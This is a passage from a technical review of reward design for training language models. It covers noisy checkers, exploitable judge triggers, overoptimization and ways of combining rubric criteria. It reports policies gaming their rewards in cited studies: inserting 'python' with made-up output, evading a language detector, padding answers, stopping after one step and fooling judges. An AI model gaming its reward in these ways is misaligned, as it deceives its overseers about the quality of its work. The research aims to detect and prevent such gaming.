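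In Plesner and colleagues' experiments on short Python problems, reversing the rewards of individual answers was worse than reversing those of whole groups. After training, Qwen3 8B's programs passed an average of 88.4% of tests with clean rewards, 88.3% with 10% noise that reversed whole groups, and 86.3% with 10% noise that reversed single answers. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only two runs with single-answer reversals. One likely reason for the gap is that single-answer reversals penalize correct answers even when the policy gets everything right. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their advantages are zero, and they stay zero when the whole group is reversed. Reversing just one gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, arguing that flipping single answers adds hardly any noise.

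The tolerance for noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that gains from noisy or even random rewards on Qwen2.5 models have failed to carry over to Llama and OLMo models. Some Qwen models may have seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The 72% figure is therefore weak evidence about how noise would affect a different model, or a task the model hasn't already partly learned.

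Errors that are the same every time do more damage than errors that vary randomly each time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on maths problems with wrong answer keys, and it did 8–10% worse than one trained on correct keys. Earlier studies had reported good results from answer keys that were supposedly 100% wrong, but Zhu and Kang found correct answers mixed into them. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, which is a real loss but far from a collapse.

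### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The most damaging errors are exploitable ones, meaning false passes that depend on something the policy can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared them with other errors in a controlled experiment. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, a task on which a program can check every answer perfectly. Both models started at around 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. They then built specific faults into the checker to see how these affected training.

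Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts, although a 50% rate of random false rejections also lowered OLMo's final accuracy. False rejections that followed a pattern delayed learning too. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting equations, the models dropped the formatting and went on learning. When the researchers had the checker reject every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all of them, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. The policy can get around false rejections that depend on an answer's form, because a correct answer in another form still earns the reward. But if the checker rejects every answer in a whole subject, the policy learns nothing in that subject.

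False passes that followed a pattern did much more harm. In one version, the checker passed any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. The model had learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by made-up output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly opened with it and then did the sum properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

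J can't explain the collapse. The checker in the "python" run never rejected a correct answer, so J couldn't fall below 0. In that case, the theory predicts slow learning or, at worst, drift. But the theory assumes that every bad answer is equally likely to pass. In this run, bad answers with the trigger always passed and other bad answers always failed, so training made bad answers with the trigger more common. Once nearly every answer contained the trigger, nearly every answer passed, and the rewards no longer favoured correct answers.

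Egashira and colleagues predict which triggers are dangerous using a measure they call conditional advantage. This is the average advantage, calculated from the true rewards, of the answers that contain the trigger. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger phrase that appears only in the two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −1, and one that appears in one right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.

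Their experiments with three-token phrases fit a simple pattern:

- If the phrase is common at the start and its conditional advantage is negative, accuracy collapses.
- If its conditional advantage is positive, accuracy usually levels off too low, even when the phrase is rare at first, because it spreads along with the correct answers.
- If the phrase is rare and its conditional advantage is negative, it tends to die out before it can do any harm.

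The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. In another version, the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, above or below, and accuracy levelled off. The researchers then had it accept close answers on one side only. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed and lowered the initial false-pass rate, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

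Using a perfect checker for some of the updates helped, but the share needed depended on the fault. Using it for one update in ten was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse required it for half the updates. In most cases the policy still produced the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

The triggers in this study were artificial, but ordinary AI judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that tended to approve standard openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another study, which trained against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. However, when researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies exploited only six, after between 68 and 478 updates.

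### Leaky tests that did little harm

A false pass can be permanent without being exploitable in this sense. For example, a wrong program that passes a task's unit tests will pass them every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such false passes affect training and preregistered the main predictions.

Zhang trained the same small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, in two ways on 250 short Python tasks. One version's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, which many wrong programs passed. The other version's rewards came from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 updates for each version.

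The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but made almost no difference to ability. On unseen tasks, the version trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 points ahead. The upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss.

Part of the explanation is that many of the apparent false passes weren't real mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases where the leaky tests rewarded a program that the stricter tests failed, and confirmed that about 48% of the programs were wrong. Faulty code still earned a lot of reward, but the share of false passes was as high at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model was already writing the same wrong programs. In the largest group of confirmed errors, all 55 programs were different. A gap in one task's tests rewards a particular mistake on that task, and there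 was no sign of a common trick that the model could carry over to other tasks.

Two more model families gave similar results on the main measurements. But all three models were small, and even a follow-up run at twice the length lasted only 800 updates. A stronger model might find a general way to exploit weak tests, which none of these models did. Zhang also tested a way to find gaps in the tests in advance that takes little compute. The untrained model writes 16 programs per task, and the evaluator counts how many pass the original tests but fail the stricter ones. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

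### When a wrong score helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, an error can even speed up learning. In the simplest case, where training on one answer has no direct effect on the others, the push on each answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage (here, its reward minus the average). A likely answer that is slightly above average can therefore gain much faster than an excellent answer that the policy rarely produces.

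Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer half the time, the best answer 1% of the time and useless answers the other 49%. The true rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the average is 0.26. The push on the mediocre answer is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.12, and the push on the best answer is 0.01 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.0074. The mediocre answer gains about 16 times as fast and soon displaces the other two. The policy then produces the best answer so rarely that it may take a very long time to catch up. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long.

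Now suppose the judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0. The average falls to 0.01, the push on the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative, and only the best answer gains. This is a direction error because training now discourages an above-average answer, yet the policy reaches the best answer sooner.

By the same reasoning, some errors hardly matter. If the judge misjudges a poor answer but still scores it below the starting average, the answer usually won't become more common. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives also has little effect, at least for a while. A harmful error that is easy to miss is giving a bad answer a middling score. The answer can then slow training in the same way as a truly mediocre one, even though its score is never the highest.

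This is an argument against partial credit when the policy is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. In coding tasks, partial credit might also encourage a model to memorize the public test cases. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained on computers around the world, used an all-or-nothing coding reward for this reason.

The proofs cover a single prompt and a much simpler model than a neural network, with exact updates and no sampling. Shang and colleagues also tried the idea on real language models, adjusting a standard accuracy measure for reward models so that harmful errors count more. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than the standard one, but its predictions were sometimes still weak. For now, the theory is more useful for explaining why a judge's accuracy and its value in training can differ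 than for deciding which errors to leave in.

### Why optimization finds the largest overestimates

Any process that looks for high scores will tend to find answers the judge has overrated. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and the judge's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The top-scoring answer will still be overrated by about 0.25 on average. With four answers the figure is about 0.10, and with 10,000 it is about 0.39. If the answers also differ in quality, the winner will usually be better than average, but part of its lead will still be error. That part matters more as the search gets harder, because scores can keep rising even after a solution is correct and complete and can't get any better.

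Training searches in much the same way, except that random overestimates don't last, since the same kind of answer will get a lower score next time. An overestimate that depends on a feature of the answer recurs, and every update makes that feature more common. With a continuous score, each extra bit of the feature earns the policy a little more reward, while a gate gives nothing more once the answer crosses the threshold. A gate is still vulnerable to a trigger that takes a bad answer all the way across, as "python" did.

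Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized against a learned reward model and used a second, larger model as the ground truth. The first model's score kept rising, while the second model's score rose and then fell.

Later studies have found the same pattern with other kinds of score. Lv and colleagues tried a reward that ignored the answer and gave 0.025 for each phrase typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21%, close to the result when answers were checked, and then declined. The model kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the right answer. A penalty for repetition didn't stop this, because the model reconsidered the problem from a new angle each time.

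Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, have a similar problem with unfinished work. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on such scores learned to write one correct step and stop. For an equation with an absolute value, it named the two cases to consider, solved neither and received a score of 0.99. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 would have passed this answer too. Gupta and Joshi report a more severe case in which training a small model against a process reward model cut its accuracy on school maths from 71% to 31%.

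When Plesner and colleagues replaced unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter AI judge, the policy's programs passed an average of 70% of tests at their best, early in training, and 65% at the end, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final figure was 87%, close to the 88% achieved by training on real tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so the difference probably lies in the incorrect results they accepted. However, there was only one run with each judge, and the policies had diverged during training.

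A stronger judge can also hide the problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, policies exploited ordinary AI judges of every size. Using judges that reason before they answer seemed to help, but when the researchers looked at the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to write answers that also fooled the model used as ground truth. These answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a well-known creative writing benchmark.

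## Combining several criteria into one training reward

Many training rewards combine several judgments. An answer to a medical question should be safe, correct, complete and readable, and a rubric may split these qualities into thirty criteria. Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so the designer has to choose a formula for combining the verdicts. That formula determines which failures a response can offset by doing well on other criteria.

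### How a weighted sum lets one criterion pay for another

The usual formula is a weighted sum, where s is the score on each criterion and w is its weight:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a judge marks each criterion pass or fail, with a weight of 3 for safety and 1 each for accuracy, completeness, clarity and format. A response that fails only safety scores 4/7, and so does one that passes only safety and accuracy. Training therefore rewards the two equally, even though the first is dangerous. When passes on some criteria offset a failure on another in this way, it is called compensation. It can also happen when a designer adds rewards for reasoning steps to a reward for the right answer, or subtracts a fixed penalty for detected cheating.

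A large enough weight on safety corrects the ranking. If safety has weight W and the other weights add up to S, the worst safe response passes nothing else and gets W points, while the best unsafe response passes everything else and gets S points. Every safe response ranks above every unsafe one exactly when W is greater than S. In the example, W has to be more than 4. With a weight of 5, the worst safe response scores 5/9 and the best unsafe one 4/9. If there are two essential criteria, each has to outweigh all the optional ones combined.

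Graded scores make this much harder. A response with a safety score of 0.6 is guaranteed to rank above one with 0.5, whatever their other scores, only if W × 0.1 is greater than S. This requires W to be more than 40, which leaves the other criteria with very little influence.

Even when the ranking is right, training can reinforce unsafe responses, because the advantage compares each response only with its own group. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are unsafe. One passes all four of the other criteria, and the other three responses pass two each. With a safety weight of 5, their rewards are 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 2/9. The first response gets an advantage of +1.73, so training makes responses like it more likely. A veto on safety would give all four a reward of 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the group.

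Designers can fit the weights instead of setting them by hand. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) fits a model so that the combined reward ranks responses correctly.

### Why the stated weight can mislead

A criterion's influence also depends on how the judge uses the scoring scale. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for responses that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by its gain.

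Suppose a judge's average safety score is 0.6 for safe responses and 0.4 for unsafe ones, while its average clarity score is 0.95 for clear responses and 0.05 for unclear ones. The difference is 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for clarity. If safety has a stated weight of 3 and clarity a stated weight of 1, multiplying each weight by its difference gives effective weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for clarity. Clarity therefore affects the reward more, although its stated weight is a third as large.

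The obvious remedy, rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain, can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B as the judge, using the true labels to get the scaling right, the share of groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because rescaling also magnifies noise. If the safety scores in the example vary randomly by about 0.1, dividing them by a gain of 0.2 raises that variation to 0.5.

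Clipping worked better. The method estimates a typical low score and a typical high score from each group, then limits every score to that range so that no single extreme score can dominate the total. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. On a second dataset with a stronger judge, the share rose from 37.0% to 42.1%, though in one other test clipping did slightly worse than the raw scores. Training Mistral-7B with raw scores raised its result on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 45.8, while training it with clipped scores raised it to 52.2.

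Converting the scores to pass or fail before adding them up was far worse. With the Mistral judge, this method put only 31.4% of groups in the right order, largely because so many responses tied.

In this study, the correct ranking of responses depends only on how many criteria each one meets, so no criterion takes priority over another. Clipping limits the influence of every criterion, including safety, so a designer who wants safety to come first needs a different formula.

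### Four alternatives to the sum

The table applies five formulas to the two responses from the first example, which tie under a weighted sum. Response A fails only safety, while Response B passes only safety and accuracy.

| Form | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Product | Safety × the average of the other four | 0 | 0.25 |
| Veto | The weighted sum, or 0 if safety fails | 0 | 0.57 |
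| Conjunctive groups | Safety and accuracy form one group (weight 4) and the rest another (weight 3); a group earns its weight only if all its criteria pass | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Piecewise switch | The safety score if it is low, otherwise the average of the other four | 0 | 0.25 |

Conjunctive groups stop compensation only within a group, so A still earns 0.43. Putting all five criteria into one group makes the reward all-or-nothing, and both responses get 0. The product and the switch give the same results here because the scores are pass or fail, but they behave differently with graded scores.

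Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with a reward that switched between two scores. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for unsafe responses, so about one in nine flagged responses was safe, and 45% of unsafe responses were not flagged.

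A switch can produce odd rewards near its threshold. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14. If its safety score were 0.16, its reward would be its helpfulness score, which might be 0.9. A safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05, less than the first response gets in either case.

### Safe-completions: multiplying helpfulness by safety

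OpenAI multiplied the scores for separate criteria to get the reward when training GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how brittle this can be. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

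Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the request. One reward model scores its safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, which acts as a veto because helpfulness is multiplied by safety and the reward is 0 however helpful the response is. Minor violations get scores between 0 and 1, which act as weights and reduce the reward according to how serious the violation is. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0.27 and 0.60, so the policy learns to give the overview.

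A high score on one criterion can still partly make up for a low score on another, as long as the low score is above 0. If the detailed answer had a safety score of 0.7, its reward would be 0.63, slightly more than the overview's. The designer therefore has to decide carefully which violations get 0 and which get an intermediate score.

Because the scores are multiplied, a helpfulness score of 0 also reduces the whole reward to 0. A perfectly safe refusal with that score gets the same reward as a severe violation. To avoid this, the helpfulness model also counts indirect help, such as explaining the refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative.

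Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with refusal training on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The two versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. Another model graded each response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

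| Type of request | Safety compared with refusal training | Helpfulness of safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain |
| Dual-use (the intent is unclear) | Better | Small gain |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point |

The gain on malicious requests comes partly from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest rating and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. The severity results are more telling, since the safe-completion model's unsafe responses tended to be less harmful. The one regression was a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illegal activity.

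Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grades. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

It's unclear how much of this came from the formula. The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also changed. The older method taught the model only to comply or refuse, while the new one taught it to choose among a direct answer, a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit requests so that the test was whether a response would materially help someone do harm. And the experiment compared the new method with refusal training, so it can't show whether multiplying the two scores works better than taking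 a weighted sum of them.

### When rubrics pay by the item

Rubrics give a policy many more chances to make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a checklist for each prompt, with instructions that leaving out an essential item "invalidates the response". But if the reward is a weighted sum, leaving one out only lowers the reward by that item's weight.

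*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the effect of training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a summed medical rubric. The model's coverage, which is its score on checklists like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the response clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

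This was predictable from the reward. A weighted sum credits each criterion according to its weight, however hard it is to meet, so a reminder to drink water can add as much as a correct decision about urgency. Before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

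Their remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. The policy earns a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets the first 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time. If the two are independent, meeting the third earns the group's weight only 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time. An easy criterion is now worth little until the policy can also meet the hard ones. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its credit if, for example, the response delays urgent care.

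| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| All-or-nothing groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

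Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Partial credit and a single overall score each worked about as well as all-or-nothing groups, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately rather than from having a hard gate. None of these rewards fully restored appropriateness, because a policy can still earn credit by adding material for another group. These results also rely on the judgments of an AI rather than clinicians.

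With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The weighted sum did better than the groups on a research benchmark where the goal was broad coverage.

### Vetoes for essential criteria and known tricks

For some tasks, a response is only as good as its weakest part. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trains models to follow instructions with several constraints. An all-or-nothing reward led to a benchmark score of 58.1, a reward proportional to the share of criteria met led to 53.6, and an equal mix of the two led to 55.7. The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage because it matched the benchmark's scoring rule.

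Other designs apply the veto only to selected criteria. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, gives weighted credit for good features, but a confirmed pitfall cancels both that credit and the credit for the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also trains on images and uses the veto with a middle band described earlier. Compared with training on final answers alone, it raised the average over 15 benchmarks on all three training sets, from 76.4 to 77.7, 76.4 to 78.1, and 77.4 to 78.2. But the full method also changed the judge's inputs and scoring, so the veto's share of these gains is unknown.

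That method also rescales each criterion's scores within a group before applying the veto, to spread out nearly tied responses. Rescaling could turn the best of several failures into a full pass, so the method caps that response at half credit. But half credit still counts as partly met, so the least bad response in a failing group can get past the veto.

Li and colleagues provide the clearest test of a veto against a weight. Their method adds criteria during training as the policy finds new ways to exploit the existing ones. At each step, a judge compares the policy's top-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the policy wrote a Python script. This satisfied the criterion, which required only "a script", so the judge added another that ruled out programming scripts.

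Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base twice with this repair process, once with the new criteria as vetoes and once with them averaged with the other criteria. The veto version did better on all three benchmarks. It scored 82.9 versus 80.8 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, and 5.3 versus 3.4 on Arena-Hard, which uses difficult user requests.

### When one criterion depends on another

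A rubric may give credit for using evidence well, but this credit makes little sense if the evidence is false. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, map such dependencies for each rubric before training. When a criterion depends on one other, its score becomes:

adjusted score = own score × (p + (1 − p) × λ)

Here p is the score of the prerequisite criterion, and λ is the share of credit the dependent criterion keeps if the prerequisite fails completely. λ is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that applies only under some condition. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but 0.3 for factual accuracy, and the dependency is strong. The evidence score becomes 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A weighted sum would keep the full 0.9, and a hard gate would reduce it to 0.

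They trained two models with each approach and averaged the scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gates | Soft dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than ignoring the dependencies. On 300 cases labelled by people, hard gates kept 23% of the credit that responses deserved, compared with 65% for the soft version. The soft version still removed most of the undeserved credit. The dependencies also had to be correct, since randomly rewired ones did slightly worse than a weighted sum on the medical benchmark.

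This seems to conflict with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where all-or-nothing groups beat a weighted sum. One likely reason is how each study used its judge. Lv, Chen and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, score every criterion separately, so one scoring mistake could remove the credit for every criterion that depended on the misjudged one. In the medical study, the judge gave one verdict on each group of criteria, which left fewer chances for a single mistake to cancel the rest. The studies also measured different things. Benchmark scores based on detailed rubrics are closer to measuring coverage, which rose in the medical study even under a weighted sum.

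### The price of a veto

A veto makes a false rejection on an essential criterion much more harmful, because the response loses its entire reward. If there are four essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently, a good response has a 0.95⁴, or about 81%, chance of passing all four. Nearly one good response in five therefore gets no reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the judge was right on 95.0% of individual criteria but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each on average.

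In group-based training, the mistake also affects the other responses. Suppose four safe responses pass four, three, two and one of the optional criteria from the first example, and the judge wrongly fails the best one on safety.

| Response | Correct advantage | Error under a weighted sum | Error under a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 4 optional criteria | +1.34 | −0.90 | −1.65 |
| Passes 3 | +0.45 | +1.51 | +0.99 |
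| Passes 2 | −0.45 | +0.30 | +0.55 |
| Passes 1 | −1.34 | −0.90 | +0.11 |

Under both formulas, training now discourages the best response. The veto does more damage because its reward of 0 pulls the average down so far that training reinforces even the worst response.

Training with unreliable vetoes can be worse than training with none. Li and colleagues tried their repair process without the reference answers, so the judge had to spot tricks unaided. Human checkers agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions, compared with 99.1% when it had the references. The resulting model scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 from ordinary rubric training with no added vetoes. It also did worse than ordinary rubric training on a second instruction-following benchmark, but better on Arena-Hard.

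The other drawback of a strict gate is that it can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Suppose a policy meets each of five criteria half the time, independently. An all-or-nothing reward passes only 1 response in 32, so about 78% of groups of eight contain no pass, and every advantage in those groups is zero. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting all the criteria into one group gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of response groups, which may be why coverage was lower. A reward of 0 also doesn't show which criterion failed. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) attributes both problems, sparse rewards and ambiguous ones, to reducing a rubric to one number for the whole response.

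A designer can limit these drawbacks by confining each veto to one part of a larger sum. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that use tools such as web search. Its reward is a weighted sum of four scores, for the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the safety of the final response and helpfulness. An agent that breaks a strict rule in one part gets a penalty score for that part but can still earn credit for the others. Programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused, which reduces the risk of a false veto.

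They compared the combined reward with two pass/fail rewards, one based on simple rules and one on a safety classifier. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9% with the combined reward, 24.2% with the rules and 26.0% with the classifier. All three versions kept most of the model's ability to use tools. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with either pass/fail reward collapsed in all three runs, leaving the model unable to complete tool-use tasks. The combined reward lowered that model's risk score from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly improved its tool use.

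Loye and colleagues' formula also gives an unfinished run a fixed reward of −0.5, while a finished run can score as low as −1, or lower if the model leaves its reasoning blank. An agent that expects to score below −0.5 by finishing would therefore earn more by not finishing. They don't report that this happened, but a designer can find such cases before training by comparing the fixed penalty with the lowest score a finished run can get.

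## Pairing a reliable check with a noisier, more detailed judge

In maths and programming, a designer can often combine two judges. One checks whether the final answer is right. It is usually reliable, but it gives a single pass or fail to a solution that may run for pages. The other, usually a process reward model, scores each step of the reasoning. It gives far more detail but makes more mistakes.

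A final-answer check leaves two gaps that a step-by-step judge might fill. The first is that a lucky answer earns as much as a well-reasoned one. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle about finding one counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. A model's solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The scale would tip even if every coin were genuine, so the rest of the reasoning has no basis. But the final answer, two weighings, is correct and earns the full reward.

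The other gap is that the policy learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are wrong. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that this happened to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 45.6% of the competition problems in MATH and 82.9% of the problems in a harder set. After one pass of training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

A designer can combine the two judges in four main ways: add their scores, count the step scores only when the final answer is right (gating), use the step scores to choose which answers to train on (selection), or use the check for the direction of each update and a more detailed signal only for its size. The table shows the advantages that addition, gating and selection would give to four answers to one problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and an equal weight on the average step score.

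| Answer | Final answer | Average step score | Check alone | Scores added | Step score counts only if right | Best right and worst wrong answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.9 | +1 | +1.36 | +1.33 | +1 |
| B | Right | 0.3 | +1 | +0.40 | +0.60 | Dropped |
| C | Wrong | 0.8 | −1 | −0.40 | −0.97 | Dropped |
| D | Wrong | 0.2 | −1 | −1.36 | −0.97 | −1 |

Scaling doesn't fit in the table because it works inside each answer. Every word in A would keep a positive advantage, but some would get more credit than others.

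Addition and gating change no signs in this group, but both can in others. Suppose three answers are right, with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a fourth is wrong. With the gate, the rewards are 1.9, 1.9, 1.1 and 0, and the mean is 1.225. The third answer falls below the mean, so training discourages it even though it is right. The designer wants this if the answer's reasoning is bad. If the step judge has misread a sound but unusual solution, discouraging it is a direction error.

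### Adding the scores

Ye and colleagues averaged each answer's step scores, multiplied the average by 0.8 and added it to the reward for correctness. The policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions, which raised its average step score, and its output quickly lost variety. All three models they tried were less accurate on maths benchmarks than when trained on correctness alone. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop, from 23.6% to 15.7%.

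Addition can still help early in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The agent worked over dozens of turns, using tools to look at frames or check audio. It got an outcome score only at the end. For some tasks this score came partly or wholly from an AI judge, so it was less reliable than a maths answer key. A different AI judge scored every turn, and Zhao and colleagues added half of its standardized score to the advantage.

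| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score, sound and transitions | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores added, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores added, weight lowered to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome scores fell. The agent made about 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes alone, and in 44.1% of attempts it ran out of budget before finishing. Looking at more frames and reasoning for longer are useful in moderation, and they probably earned high turn scores even when the agent was no closer to delivering an edit.

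In the version that worked best, the weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and stayed there until training ended at update 50. Almost all the benefit over outcome-only training was on sound and transitions, the longest task. In the untrained model's attempts at that task, 16.7% of turns were good and 35.8% were bad, a more even mix than in the other tasks. An outcome score gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so the turn scores had more to add on this task. On the other three tasks, the average was 0.568 with the lowered weight and 0.559 with outcomes alone.

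Zhao and colleagues chose when to lower the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. On a new task, the designer would have to watch for the point where the turn scores keep rising but the outcome score doesn't. The score for sound and transitions comes from only 26 test tasks.

### Gating one judge on the other

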